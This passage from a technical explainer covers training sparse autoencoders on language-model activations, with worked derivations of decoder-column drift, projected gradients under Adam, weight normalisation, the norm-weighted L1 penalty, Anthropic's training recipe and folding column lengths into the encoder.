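| Reconstruction error | Stays level or falls | Usually rises |

The total loss may also keep falling long after the reconstruction error and L0 level off. Another sign of drift is a wide spread of column lengths, with the longest columns belonging to the latents that contribute most. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021), which studies a related model, recommends unit-length columns partly because a few columns with large weights could otherwise dominate the reconstruction.

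Drift also affects steering with the finished autoencoder, because the same activation adds a longer vector once the decoder column has grown. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that equal activations in two autoencoders are not necessarily equal interventions.

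## How does fixing decoder columns to unit length work, and why does it need a projected gradient?

If every decoder column must have length 1 (the unit-norm constraint), training can no longer lower the L1 penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. The simplest way to enforce the constraint is to divide each column by its length after every training step. This works less well with Adam, because the gradient still includes a part that would lengthen the columns, and Adam's running averages include that part even though the division cancels its effect on the length. Researchers therefore remove it before passing the gradient to Adam, and the remainder is called the projected gradient.

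### Length constraints in sparse coding

The constraint comes from sparse coding, an older method that also writes each input as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors. Sparse coding needs no encoder because it searches, for each input, for the coefficients (the equivalent of a latent's activations) that minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) used this method to learn 192 vectors from 16-by-16-pixel patches of nature photographs. The learned vectors resembled the patterns of light that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to. During training, Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each vector so that all the coefficients kept the same variance.

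This rule stops the coefficients from shrinking, but the vectors can still differ in length. A vector that explains more of the images becomes longer because its coefficient cannot vary more than the other coefficients.

Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, normalised the vectors because they would otherwise "grow without bound". He called this "rather ad hoc" and suggested a more principled way to limit their length. If the method keeps a range of plausible values with spread σ_i for each coefficient, instead of a single best value, the expected reconstruction error gains a term σ_i²‖d_i‖². This term grows with the length of the vector, like the weight decay term μ‖d_i‖² in the previous section. In preliminary tests, using a range of values made no significant difference to the solutions. However, Olshausen kept the vectors normalised in those tests, so they could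 not show whether the new term could replace the normalisation.

By 2009, limiting column length was common practice. In *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009), Mairal and colleagues describe the usual rule as a length of at most 1 and explain that large columns would allow arbitrarily small coefficients. *Dictionary Identification* (2009), a theoretical paper, starts from the same kind of limit, then replaces it with a length of exactly 1 and leaves the reader to check that this does not change the optimum.

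If decoder columns can have length at most 1, then at the optimum every latent that activates has a column of length exactly 1. Suppose such a column had length 1/2. Rescaling the latent by c_i = 2 would double the column's length to 1, which the limit allows, and halve the latent's L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. The shorter column therefore cannot be optimal, and the same argument works for any length below 1. If a latent never activates, its column's length doesn't affect the loss, so we can set it to 1.

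The choice of 1 is also arbitrary. By the rescaling argument, limiting column norms to C with L1 coefficient λ is equivalent to limiting them to 1 with coefficient λ/C.

The "at most 1" version is easier to handle mathematically because the vectors of length at most 1 form a solid ball, which is convex. This means the average of any two points in the ball is also in the ball. The vectors of length exactly 1 form only the ball's surface, which isn't convex. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and so isn't on the surface. Sparse coding often alternates between finding the coefficients with the columns fixed and finding the columns with the coefficients fixed. Under the "at most 1" constraint, each step is a convex problem, so any local minimum of that step is also a global one.

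### Regularising the variance of the activations

Evtimova and LeCun, whose autoencoders collapsed without any safeguard, proposed a penalty that leaves the decoder unconstrained. Like Olshausen and Field, they control the variance of each coefficient. For every latent j, Evtimova and LeCun add

β [max(0, T − s_j)]²

to the loss, where s_j is the standard deviation of the latent's activation over a batch of inputs, and T and β are constants. The penalty is zero while s_j is at least T. Rescaling that shrinks the activations shrinks s_j too, so it eventually raises this penalty.

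That prevents collapse only if β is large enough. Suppose we rescale one latent while keeping its contribution to the output fixed. Its L1 penalty over the batch is λks_j, where s_j is the standard deviation of its activations and k is their sum divided by s_j, a ratio that rescaling does not change. Minimising λks_j + β(T − s_j)² gives s_j = T − λk/(2β), which is slightly below the threshold T if β is large. If β is smaller than λk/(2T), the minimum is at s_j = 0 and the latent collapses.

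This method works with any decoder, including one with hidden layers, where it is less clear which weights to constrain. For linear decoders, Evtimova and LeCun found that it gave features and reconstruction quality comparable to those from unit-length columns. However, the best activations for one input now depend on the other inputs in its batch, so after training Evtimova and LeCun use their encoder's predictions, which do not depend on the batch.

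### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

The two 2023 papers that brought sparse autoencoders to language models both fixed their decoder columns at length 1. Cunningham and colleagues used tied weights, so their constraint also fixed every encoder row at length 1. Bricken and colleagues used separate encoder and decoder matrices and constrained only the decoder columns.

The free encoder row lets a latent better correct its output. Suppose the input is g times a latent's unit-length decoder column and the latent's bias is −0.5. If the encoder row equals the decoder column, the activation is g − 0.5, which is 0.5 too low. A row that is 20% longer gives 1.2g − 0.5, which is correct at g = 2.5 and close for nearby values.

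Cunningham and colleagues trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and describe no special treatment of the gradient. Bricken and colleagues also used Adam. At first they only reset every decoder column to length 1 after each step, but they got better results when they also changed the gradient.

### The training step

With separate encoder and decoder weights, one step of the improved procedure goes as follows:

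1. Compute the loss on a batch and its gradient with respect to all the weights. Call the gradient for column i g_i.
2. Replace g_i with g_i − (g_i·d_i)d_i.
3. Let Adam update all the weights, using the modified gradients for the decoder.
4. Divide each d_i by its length.

Step 2 is the projection. Since d_i has length 1, g_i·d_i is the gradient's component along the column, and (g_i·d_i)d_i is that component as a vector. Subtracting it leaves a gradient perpendicular to the column, which can turn the column but has no component that lengthens or shortens it. If the column's length may differ slightly from 1, we need to divide g_i·d_i by ‖d_i‖² first. The code in Stevens's practical notes, *Training SAEs* (last updated November 2025), includes this division and skips any column of length zero.

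Step 4 is still necessary because the column's length can change in step 3. Even an exactly perpendicular step lengthens the column a little, because the old column and the step are the short sides of a right triangle whose long side is the new column. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam can move a column of 512 entries by at most 0.0023 per step. A perpendicular step of that size increases the column's length from 1 to 1.0000026, and a million such steps without resetting would increase it to about 2.5.

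Adam also changes the direction of the step. It divides each entry of its average gradient by a different number, so a vector that was perpendicular to the column usually stops being perpendicular. The average also includes gradients from earlier steps, roughly the last ten at the usual decay rate of 0.9. Those gradients were perpendicular to the column as it pointed then, and the column may have turned since.

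### How strongly the loss pushes a column to lengthen

Removing this part of the gradient is worthwhile, even though step 4 would cancel it anyway, because it does not average out over training or disappear when the autoencoder converges.

The derivation of the drift equation started from the identity

d_i·∂R/∂d_i = w_i·∂R/∂w_i + b_i ∂R/∂b_i

Suppose that the encoder weights of latent i have reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the whole loss with respect to w_i and b_i is zero. The reconstruction gradient must then be equal and opposite to the gradient of the L1 penalty:

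∂R/∂w_i = −∂(λE[f_i])/∂w_i, ∂R/∂b_i = −∂(λE[f_i])/∂b_i

Substituting these into the first equation gives

d_i·∂R/∂d_i = −[w_i·∂(λE[f_i])/∂w_i + b_i ∂(λE[f_i])/∂b_i]

The expression in brackets equals λE[f_i], as in the drift derivation. Therefore

d_i·∂R/∂d_i = −λE[f_i]

The L1 penalty does not contain d_i, so this is also the component of the full loss gradient along a unit-length column. It is negative, so gradient descent lengthens the column. Its magnitude is exactly λE[f_i], which is larger for latents that are active more often or more strongly. This result holds whenever the latent's own encoder weights are stationary, even if the decoder is still changing.

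As in the drift calculation, the push comes from shrinkage. The gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the column is −2E[f_i(x − x̂)], so the formula is equivalent to

E[f_i d_i·(x − x̂)] = (λ/2)E[f_i]

When the latent is active, the reconstruction falls short along d_i by an activation-weighted average of λ/2. In the one-latent example with λ = 1, the activation and the error are both 1/2, so the gradient is −2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = −1/2, which equals −λE[f_i].

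The same formula holds for columns shorter than 1, so if the constraint is "length at most 1", the loss lengthens every active latent's column until it reaches 1.

At the best decoder that satisfies the constraint, turning a column in any direction cannot lower the loss to first order, so the part of the gradient perpendicular to the column is zero. The remaining gradient is −λE[f_i]d_i, whereas an unconstrained weight has an average gradient of zero at its optimum. This remaining gradient would matter little for plain gradient descent, but Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient and can therefore turn even a small, persistent gradient into a substantial step.

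### One step in two dimensions

Suppose a column is d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and its gradient is g = (−1, −0.5). Then g·d = −0.6 − 0.4 = −1, so gradient descent pushes the column to lengthen with strength 1. The part of the gradient along the column is −1 × d = (−0.6, −0.8). Subtracting it leaves (−0.4, 0.3), which is perpendicular to the column because −0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0. To lower the loss, the column should move in the opposite direction, (0.4, −0.3), which turns it towards the first axis.

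We use a learning rate of 0.1, far larger than in practice, to make the differences easy to see. Plain gradient descent subtracts 0.1 times the gradient. Adam's first step is based on only one gradient, so it divides each gradient entry by its own absolute value. Each weight therefore moves by 0.1 in the direction opposite to its gradient.

| Method | Column after the step | Length | Column after resetting | Angle turned |
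|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reset only | (0.70, 0.85) | 1.101 | (0.636, 0.772) | 2.6° |
| Gradient descent, projected gradient | (0.64, 0.77) | 1.001 | (0.639, 0.769) | 2.9° |
| Adam, reset only | (0.70, 0.90) | 1.140 | (0.614, 0.789) | 1.0° |
| Adam, projected gradient | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.990 | (0.707, 0.707) | 8.1° |

With gradient descent, the projection makes little difference. The unprojected step makes the column about 10% longer, so the same sideways movement turns it through a slightly smaller angle. The difference is even smaller at realistic learning rates.

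With Adam, the column turns eight times as far when we project the gradient. Without projection, both entries of the gradient are negative because the part that lengthens the column outweighs the part that turns it. Adam therefore increases both entries of the column by the same amount, which mostly lengthens it, and the reset to unit length cancels that lengthening.

The small turn that remains does not depend on the perpendicular part of the gradient. If that part were zero, the gradient would be (−0.6, −0.8), and Adam would still take a step of (0.1, 0.1) and turn the column by 1°, although it should not turn at all. If the perpendicular part were reversed, the gradient would be (−0.2, −1.1), and Adam would take the same step, turning the column the wrong way. With the projected gradient, the step in the reversed case is (−0.1, 0.1), which turns the column the right way.

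The last row of the table also shows why the column must still be reset to unit length after the gradient is projected. Adam scaled the perpendicular gradient (−0.4, 0.3) into a step of (0.1, −0.1), which is not perpendicular to the column, and the column's length fell to 0.99.

### What happens over many steps

The first-step example overstates the effect later in training, when Adam's averages cover many batches and the gradient is very noisy, but the two problems it illustrates remain.

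Without projection, a column may settle in the wrong direction. The average gradient at the best direction is −λE[f_i]d_i, which is parallel to the column. Adam divides its entries by different numbers, so the step usually points somewhat to one side of the column and moves it away from the optimum. The column keeps moving until a perpendicular gradient builds up that balances the error. If the divisors come mainly from noise, the column tilts towards entries with less noisy gradients. With projection, the average gradient at the best direction is zero in every entry and stays zero after Adam's division, so the optimum does not move.

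The push also inflates Adam's running average of squared gradients, which makes every step smaller, including the part that turns the column. With the usual decay rate of 0.999, this average covers about the last thousand steps. Resetting the column to unit length changes the weights but not Adam's averages, so the push still affects later steps.

How much this matters depends on the size of the push relative to the noise, which we can estimate roughly. This is an original calculation. Let p be the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active, a its typical activation, B the batch size and ‖r‖ the typical length of the reconstruction error x − x̂. The push has strength λpa. A batch contains about pB tokens on which the latent is active, and each adds a gradient of length 2a‖r‖/B. If these gradients point in mostly unrelated directions, their random part has a total length of about 2a‖r‖√(p/B).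 Dividing the push by the noise gives

λ√(pB)/(2‖r‖)

With λ = 1, ‖r‖ = 5 and a batch of 8,192 (the size Bricken and colleagues used), the ratio of push to noise is about 0.9 for a latent active on 1% of tokens. If the push and the noise are both spread evenly over the entries, the average squared gradient is 1.8 times as large as with noise alone, and the steps are about 26% smaller. For a latent active on 0.01% of tokens, the ratio is 0.09 and the steps shrink by only 0.4%. Skipping the projection should therefore mostly affect frequent latents, especially with large batches and a high λ. A higher learning rate could compensate for the smaller steps but would not correct the tilt.

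### The published evidence

Bricken and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between the gradient Adam uses and the true gradient, since the reset discards any change in length. They report that removing the parallel part of the gradient first gave a "small but real reduction in total loss". They do not say how large the reduction was, or how the projection affected L0 and reconstruction error separately.

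They also published no rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). They had introduced their changes to the standard autoencoder at different times, and the changes could interact, so they offered intuition and anecdotal evidence instead. They list the changes in rough order of importance, with this one last, after the decoder bias, untied weights, resampling of dead latents and choice of learning rate.

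The arithmetic above makes a small improvement plausible, because most latents are active on few tokens and noise should dominate their gradients. We can't tell from it how much the improvement would matter in practice, for instance whether the resulting latents would be easier to interpret. Practitioners have adopted the method anyway. Stevens recommends it so that Adam "doesn't do anything funny with moments" (Adam's two running averages) and credits Bricken and colleagues with the idea.

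Better evidence that the constraint itself can help comes from a different model. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* compares two autoencoders on natural images, both with 450 latents, one with unit-length decoder columns and one without. The constraint reduced the number of columns that looked like noise from 296 to 76 and the reconstruction error from 0.00875 to 0.00769. However, this model adds random noise to its activations, and its penalty rises without limit if the activations and their noise both shrink towards zero. Even without the constraint, it could not keep lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns. Jiang and de la Iglesia, who ran the comparison, suspect that without the constraint a few columns received most of the gradient and the rest were barely trained. They took a gradient step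 and then reset the lengths, so their result does not show whether projecting the gradient helps.

### Weight normalisation

We can also build the constraint into the formula for the column. Weight normalisation stores a vector v of any length and computes the decoder column from it as

d = v/‖v‖

The column has length 1 whatever v is, and an ordinary optimiser can update v with no constraint. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to v is

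(g − (g·d)d)/‖v‖

where g is the gradient with respect to d. The numerator is exactly the projected gradient from step 2. The software that computes gradients automatically will therefore do the projection without any extra code. This makes sense geometrically: changing the length of v has no effect on d, so the gradient has no component in that direction.

The length of v does affect how fast the column turns, because an Adam step of fixed size turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one. With 512 entries and a learning rate of 0.0001, a step can turn a vector of length 1 by at most 0.13 degrees, so a quarter turn takes at least about 700 steps. Perpendicular steps gradually lengthen v, just as they would lengthen a column that we never reset. If v reached a length of 2.5 after a million steps, each step would turn the column only 40% as far as at the start. In effect, the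 learning rate falls during training, by an amount that may differ between latents.

Resetting v to length 1 after each step prevents this and leaves the column unchanged. When ‖v‖ = 1, v and d are the same vector and the gradient with respect to v is g − (g·d)d, so weight normalisation with this reset is identical to the four-step procedure. Without the reset, training needs no constraint and no custom code around the optimiser, but the learning rate is less predictable. Jiang and de la Iglesia describe unit-length columns as a special case of weight normalisation, in which the scale factor that the method usually learns for each vector equals 1.

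### Optimisers built for the sphere

The unit-length vectors form a sphere, and optimisers exist that move along a sphere directly. Their gradient is the projected one. To take a step, they move the column along a great circle, the curved equivalent of a straight line. If t is a unit vector perpendicular to d and θ is the angle to turn, the new column is

d cos θ + t sin θ

The rotated column has length exactly 1, so it doesn't need to be rescaled. For example, if the column is (0.6, 0.8) and the projected gradient is (−0.4, 0.3), the unit vector opposite the projected gradient is t = (0.8, −0.6). Rotating the column toward t by θ = 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) gives (0.677, 0.736).

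An optimiser that keeps running averages needs two more changes so that each step only rotates the column. After each step, it must remove any component of its average gradient that points along the new column. It must also keep one average squared gradient per column instead of one per entry, because dividing the entries by different numbers would give the step a component along the column.

The four-step procedure approximates this with ordinary Adam. The old gradients and uneven division leave small errors. The reset corrects the column's length but not the errors in its direction, so the column does not turn in exactly the direction of steepest descent. This is a limited drawback because Adam does not follow that direction for unconstrained weights either.

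### The order of operations in a 2026 implementation

Implementations differ in when they reset the columns to unit length. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, including ones with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. After computing the gradient, they remove the part parallel to each column, then rescale the column to unit length. They say they do this to take the gradient step in the plane tangent to the sphere, which implies that the optimiser step comes last.

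In the four-step procedure, the reset comes after the optimiser step, so the columns have length exactly 1 whenever the autoencoder processes a batch. In the 2026 version, the previous optimiser step has left the columns slightly off length 1 at that point. With 512 entries per column and a learning rate of 0.0001, the error is at most about 0.2%, and it cannot accumulate because the next reset removes it. The difference during training should therefore be negligible.

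Training finishes with an optimiser step, so the final decoder columns are not exactly of unit length. Gerasimov and colleagues correct this by dividing each column by its norm and multiplying the corresponding latent's encoder weights and bias by the same norm, which leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged. This conversion is called folding.

The resets during training don't adjust the encoder to compensate, so shortening a column from 1.002 to 1 reduces the latent's contribution to the reconstruction by 0.2%. In the two-dimensional example, where Adam lengthened the column to 1.14, the reset reduces the contribution by 12%. Projecting the gradient makes these changes smaller because the columns move less along their own direction. Folding each column's length into the encoder after every step would avoid them, but it would also raise the latent's activations and change encoder weights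 that Adam is updating at the same time.

### What the constraint costs

Projecting the gradient and resetting the columns to unit length add little computation. Together they take a few arithmetic operations per decoder weight on each step, while encoding a batch of 8,192 inputs takes 8,192 multiplications per encoder weight.

The larger difficulty is implementing the constraint correctly. Standard training software computes the gradients and then updates the weights, so the constraint requires custom code to project the gradients before the update and reset the column lengths after it. Without the reset, the columns can drift from unit length while the loss falls and no error message appears. If the software splits each decoder column across several processors, they must exchange information on each step to compute the column's length and its dot product with the gradient.

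The projection should also come before gradient clipping. Clipping, a common practice that Stevens recommends for sparse autoencoders, limits the total size of the gradient. If it comes first, the gradient component that would lengthen the decoder columns counts towards the limit, so clipping may shrink the useful gradients because of a component that the projection then removes.

Any procedure that rewrites decoder columns during training must also keep them at unit length. When Bricken and colleagues revive a dead latent, they set its decoder column to a badly reconstructed input, scaled to length 1. They also reset Adam's averages for the weights they change. Otherwise, the averages would still come from gradients for the old column, which need not be perpendicular to the new one.

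## How does weighting each latent's penalty by its decoder norm work?

Researchers can include the length of each decoder column in the penalty instead of fixing it. They multiply each activation by the length of its decoder column before summing, so shrinking the activation and lengthening the column in proportion no longer lowers the penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of informal research notes, presents this as the most important change to the company's training method since Bricken and colleagues' work.

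### The loss

The new loss is the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)‖d_i‖

Rescaling divides f_i(x) by c_i and multiplies the length of d_i by c_i, so each term of the penalty becomes

(f_i(x)/c_i)(c_i‖d_i‖) = f_i(x)‖d_i‖

The reconstruction does not change either, so every rescaled version of an autoencoder has the same loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore call this penalty the reparameterisation-invariant L1, or RI-L1.

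The product f_i(x)‖d_i‖ is the length of f_i(x)d_i, the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction. The penalty is λ times the sum of these lengths over all latents. A latent with activation 4 and a decoder column of length 1 therefore has a penalty of 4λ, and so does a latent with activation 0.04 and a column of length 100.

In the earlier example with the input (1, 1), making two of the three columns ten times longer made the L1 penalty lower for the less sparse code. With the weighted penalty, the one-latent code costs 1.41λ and the two-latent code costs 2λ, whatever the lengths of the columns.

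The new penalty does not remove shrinkage. In the one-latent example with a column of length D, the loss is now

(1 − Df)² + λDf

This loss depends only on the output Df and is smallest when Df = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best output is 0.5 and the minimum loss is 0.75 for every D, whereas under the plain L1 penalty the minimum loss fell to 0.00998 at D = 100. Anthropic lists shrinkage among the things its method could still improve.

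### Why the optimum is the same as with unit-length columns

The weighted penalty and the unit-norm constraint have the same minimum loss for the same λ. We can prove this by showing that each problem can reach any loss the other can.

If every decoder column has length 1, then f_i‖d_i‖ = f_i, so the weighted penalty equals the plain L1 penalty. Any autoencoder that satisfies this constraint therefore has the same loss under either penalty, and the best weighted loss cannot be higher than the best constrained loss.

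For the other direction, take any autoencoder with unconstrained, nonzero decoder columns and rescale each latent by c_i = 1/‖d_i‖. This leaves the reconstruction and the weighted penalty unchanged. Every column now has length 1, so the weighted penalty equals the plain L1 penalty. The rescaled autoencoder satisfies the constraint and has the same loss, so the best constrained loss cannot be higher than the best weighted loss. The two are therefore equal.

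A decoder column of length zero needs separate treatment because we cannot divide by its length. Its latent adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty, even if its activation is large. We can replace the column with any unit vector and set the latent's encoder row and bias to zero, which makes its activation zero on every input. The loss stays the same, but L0 may fall because the original latent counted as active whenever f_i was positive.

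When no decoder column is zero, the same mapping matches up the local minima of the two versions. If a small change to the unit-length version lowers its loss, the corresponding small change to the original lowers its loss too, and vice versa. The weighted penalty therefore adds no new local minima, except possibly where a column is zero.

Each unit-length optimum corresponds to many optima of the weighted problem, since we can choose every c_i freely. The loss does not determine the decoder columns' lengths, so their final lengths depend on their initialisation and the optimiser's updates.

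### The gradient on the decoder column

The weighted penalty, unlike the plain one, has a gradient with respect to d_i:

λE[f_i] d_i/‖d_i‖

This vector points along the column and has length λE[f_i]. Gradient descent subtracts it, so the penalty now shortens the column.

The previous section showed that the reconstruction error lengthens a unit column with strength λE[f_i] once the encoder is stationary. The same argument works here. The weighted penalty is λ‖d_i‖E[f_i], and it doubles when w_i and b_i both double. If the gradient of the whole loss with respect to w_i and b_i is zero, then

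d_i·∂R/∂d_i = w_i·∂R/∂w_i + b_i ∂R/∂b_i = −λ‖d_i‖E[f_i]

Dividing by ‖d_i‖ gives the reconstruction gradient's component along the column, −λE[f_i]. The penalty gradient's component along the column is +λE[f_i], so the two cancel whatever the column's length. In the one-latent example with D = 1 and λ = 1, the penalty gradient is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 and the reconstruction gradient is −1/2.

Training with the weighted penalty therefore needs neither a projection nor a reset, so researchers can use a standard optimiser unchanged. At an optimum, the average gradient is zero in every entry, so it stays zero after Adam divides each entry by a different number. This avoids the tilt that Adam can cause when a researcher only resets the columns.

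We can also repeat the drift calculation without assuming that the encoder is stationary. Write L for the whole loss. Rescaling leaves L unchanged, so

d_i·∂L/∂d_i = w_i·∂L/∂w_i + b_i ∂L/∂b_i

and under gradient flow

d/dt (‖d_i‖² − ‖w_i‖² − b_i²) = 0

With the plain L1 penalty, the right side was 2λE[f_i], which made the decoder columns grow throughout training. With the weighted penalty, the difference between the squared norms of each latent's decoder column and encoder stays at its starting value.

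If each encoder row starts as a copy of its decoder column and the bias starts at zero, this difference is zero, and ‖d_i‖² equals ‖w_i‖² + b_i² throughout training. Suppose a trained latent, rescaled so that its column has unit length, has an encoder row of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.5. The row and bias together have size √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3. Rescaling the latent doesn't change the product of this size and the column's length, which is therefore 1.3 at any scale. With free columns, the two factors must be equal, so the column has length √1.3 ≈ 1.14. Under gradient flow, a latent that ends up computing this function has a column of this length whether the column's initial length was 0.1 or 1.

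### Why equal optima do not give equal training

The conservation law does not hold exactly in real training, which uses finite steps and usually Adam. Two autoencoders that compute the same function always have the same weighted loss, but the next update can affect them differently if their decoder columns have different lengths.

With a learning rate of 0.00005 and 512 entries per column, an Adam step moves a column a distance of at most 0.00005 × √512 ≈ 0.00113. The shorter the column, the further this step turns it:

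| Column length | Largest turn per step | Steps needed for a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065° | At least 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.13° | At least 700 |
| 0.1 | 0.65° | At least 140 |

At the same learning rate, a decoder column of length 0.1 can change direction about ten times as fast as a column of length 1. A learning rate of 0.00005 on columns of length 0.1 therefore affects direction about as much as a learning rate of 0.0005 on unit-length columns. A researcher who switches from the unit-norm constraint to the weighted penalty without changing the learning rate may also be changing how fast the columns learn.

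Plain gradient descent is even more sensitive to the length of a decoder column. If a column becomes ten times shorter and the encoder compensates, the activations become ten times larger. The part of the gradient that turns the column is proportional to the activations, so it also becomes ten times larger. Because the step is ten times longer and the column is ten times shorter, each step turns the column a hundred times as far.

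This matches known results for weights whose length does not affect a network's output, such as weights followed by a normalisation layer. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018), multiplying the initial size of such weights by C is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by C² under gradient descent. With Adam, it is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by C, because the size of the gradient mostly cancels. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derive both cases from how each optimiser's update depends on the size of the weights. Their theory does not apply to a decoder column alone, because lengthening the column without changing the encoder changes the output.

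If we make a latent's decoder column ten times shorter and its encoder row ten times longer, Adam rotates the column ten times as fast and the row a tenth as fast. The column's length therefore also sets how quickly the decoder learns relative to the encoder.

### How the lengths change during training

The columns change length during training, and the speed at which they turn changes too. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models trained with Adam and no weight decay. The size of Adam's update stays roughly constant while the weights grow, so the effective learning rate falls.

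The following estimate of this effect's size for decoder columns is an original calculation. Suppose every step has the maximum length of 0.00113 and is perpendicular to the column. The column's squared length then grows by 0.00000128 per step at the full learning rate. Over 200,000 steps, with a learning rate that falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of them, the squared length grows by about 0.22. A column that starts at length 0.1 ends at 0.48, and one that starts at length 1 ends at 1.11.

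The tenfold difference in length at the start has become a difference of about 2.3. In a real run, steps are usually smaller than the maximum, and the reconstruction error also changes the lengths directly. Still, the estimate suggests that a short initial length matters most early in training, while the columns' directions are still forming.

### Gradient clipping

The effect of gradient clipping also depends on scale. If the gradients of a latent's decoder column and encoder each have norm 0.5, and all other gradients are negligible, the total norm is 0.71 and clipping at 1 has no effect. Making the column ten times shorter and the encoder ten times larger changes the column gradient to 5 and the encoder gradient to 0.05. The total norm is then about 5, so clipping divides every gradient in the autoencoder by about 5.

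Adam would cancel the clipping factor if it were the same on every step, although *HyperAdam* (2018) notes that the cancellation is exact only if we ignore the small constant in Adam's denominator. In practice the factor varies from batch to batch, so batches with large gradients count for less in Adam's running averages. Column length affects which batches have large gradients.

### Anthropic's training recipe

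Anthropic published the weighted penalty as part of a set of changes, several of which also concern scale. The researchers aimed to lower the training loss. They had not tested every choice separately, and they asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The decoder columns start in random directions with the same length, between 0.05 and 1, and all biases start at zero. Anthropic says it chose this length in an unprincipled way, based on the number of entries n in each input vector and the number of latents m. It suggests that 0.1 is reasonable in most cases.

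A short calculation, which does not come from the notes, shows why the best length depends on n and m. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, meaning that each row w_i is a copy of the column d_i. If all columns have length ℓ, an active latent adds a vector along its column, with a length of ℓ² times the input's component in that direction. About half of the m latents are active. If their directions are random, their contributions add up on average to

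x̂ ≈ ℓ² (m/2n) x

With n = 512 and m = 131,072, m/2n is 128. An initial length of 1 therefore gives an initial output about 128 times as large as the input, and a length of 0.1 gives one 1.28 times as large. The ideal length by this calculation is √(2n/m) = 0.088. If m is eight times larger, the ideal falls to 0.031, and an initial length of 0.1 gives an output about ten times too large. This fits the researchers' observation that the initial reconstruction error increases with m. They suspect that a better initialisation might let them remove gradient clipping.

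Copying the decoder into the encoder at initialization also makes each latent add a vector along the direction that activates it. A latent is active when the input points partly along its encoder row, so the vector it adds also points partly toward the input. If the encoder rows and decoder columns were independent, about half of the active latents would at first add a vector that moves the reconstruction away from the input. The encoder and decoder can differ after the first training step.

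The coefficient λ starts at zero and rises linearly over the first 5% of training to its final value, which is 5 by default. This default is for data scaled so that the average input has length √n, which makes the component of an input along a random direction typically about 1. Adding a latent with a unit-length decoder column lowers the loss only if the remaining error has a component of more than λ/2 = 2.5 along that column. For a random direction, the chance of this is about 0.6% under a normal distribution. If λ were 5 from the start, the penalty would push most latents towards zero before they had learned useful directions, which is a plausible reason for the gradual increase.

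The researchers train with Adam and no weight decay. Weight decay would add a term that depends on column length, so the loss would no longer be invariant under rescaling. The default learning rate is 0.00005, which falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. The researchers clip the gradient norm to 1 and train for about 200,000 steps with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 inputs.

Unlike Bricken and colleagues, they do not resample dead latents, because less than 1% of their latents were dead at the end of training, meaning that they did not activate on 10 million samples. Larger runs had more dead latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the same weighted loss on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of latents were dead in a dictionary of one million, 35% in a dictionary of four million and 65% in one of 34 million. The weighted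 penalty does not revive dead latents, because when a latent's activation is always zero, both the reconstruction error and the penalty have zero gradient with respect to its decoder column and its encoder.

Other groups adopted much of the recipe. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the weighted penalty for one version of their gated autoencoders and initialized its decoder columns at length 0.1. In all their autoencoders, they initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder, and in every type except TopK they raised λ gradually over 10,000 steps. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source training library SAELens, includes an example L1 run with the recipe's learning rate, final λ, 5% warm-up and decay over the last 20% of steps. The guide now labels the L1 autoencoder a legacy architecture.

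### Folding the length into the encoder

An autoencoder trained with the weighted penalty usually ends up with columns of many different lengths. Its raw activations are therefore not comparable between latents, so Anthropic folds the finished autoencoder. As in the equivalence proof, this multiplies each latent's encoder row and bias by the length of its decoder column and divides the column by the same length. The decoder bias stays unchanged. For example, take a latent with

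w = (2, 1), b = −1, d = (0.3, 0.4)

and the input x = (1, 2). The activation is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the latent adds 3 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.9, 1.2) to the reconstruction. The column has length 0.5, so folding gives

w′ = (1, 0.5), b′ = −0.5, d′ = (0.6, 0.8)

The new activation is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the latent adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2), as before. The new activation equals the old activation times the old column length, 3 × 0.5. In general, the activations of a folded autoencoder are the norm-weighted activations f_i‖d_i‖ of the original.

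It is easy to forget to rescale the encoder bias, so code that folds an autoencoder should check that the reconstructions before and after folding match up to rounding error.

If a decoder column is exactly zero, the code should skip the division and assign any unit vector, as in the equivalence proof. The formulas assume a plain ReLU. If latents have a separate activation threshold, it must be rescaled too.

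Folding changes neither the reconstruction nor the weighted loss. Because the folded columns have length 1, the weighted penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty, and the loss can be compared directly with that of an autoencoder trained under the unit-norm constraint with the same λ and data. The unweighted sum of activations before folding can't be compared this way.

### Reading activation values

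Researchers can also skip folding and compute f_i‖d_i‖ whenever they need an activation. Templeton and colleagues define "feature activation" as this product and use the unit-length vector d_i/‖d_i‖ as the feature's direction. Both approaches give the same values.

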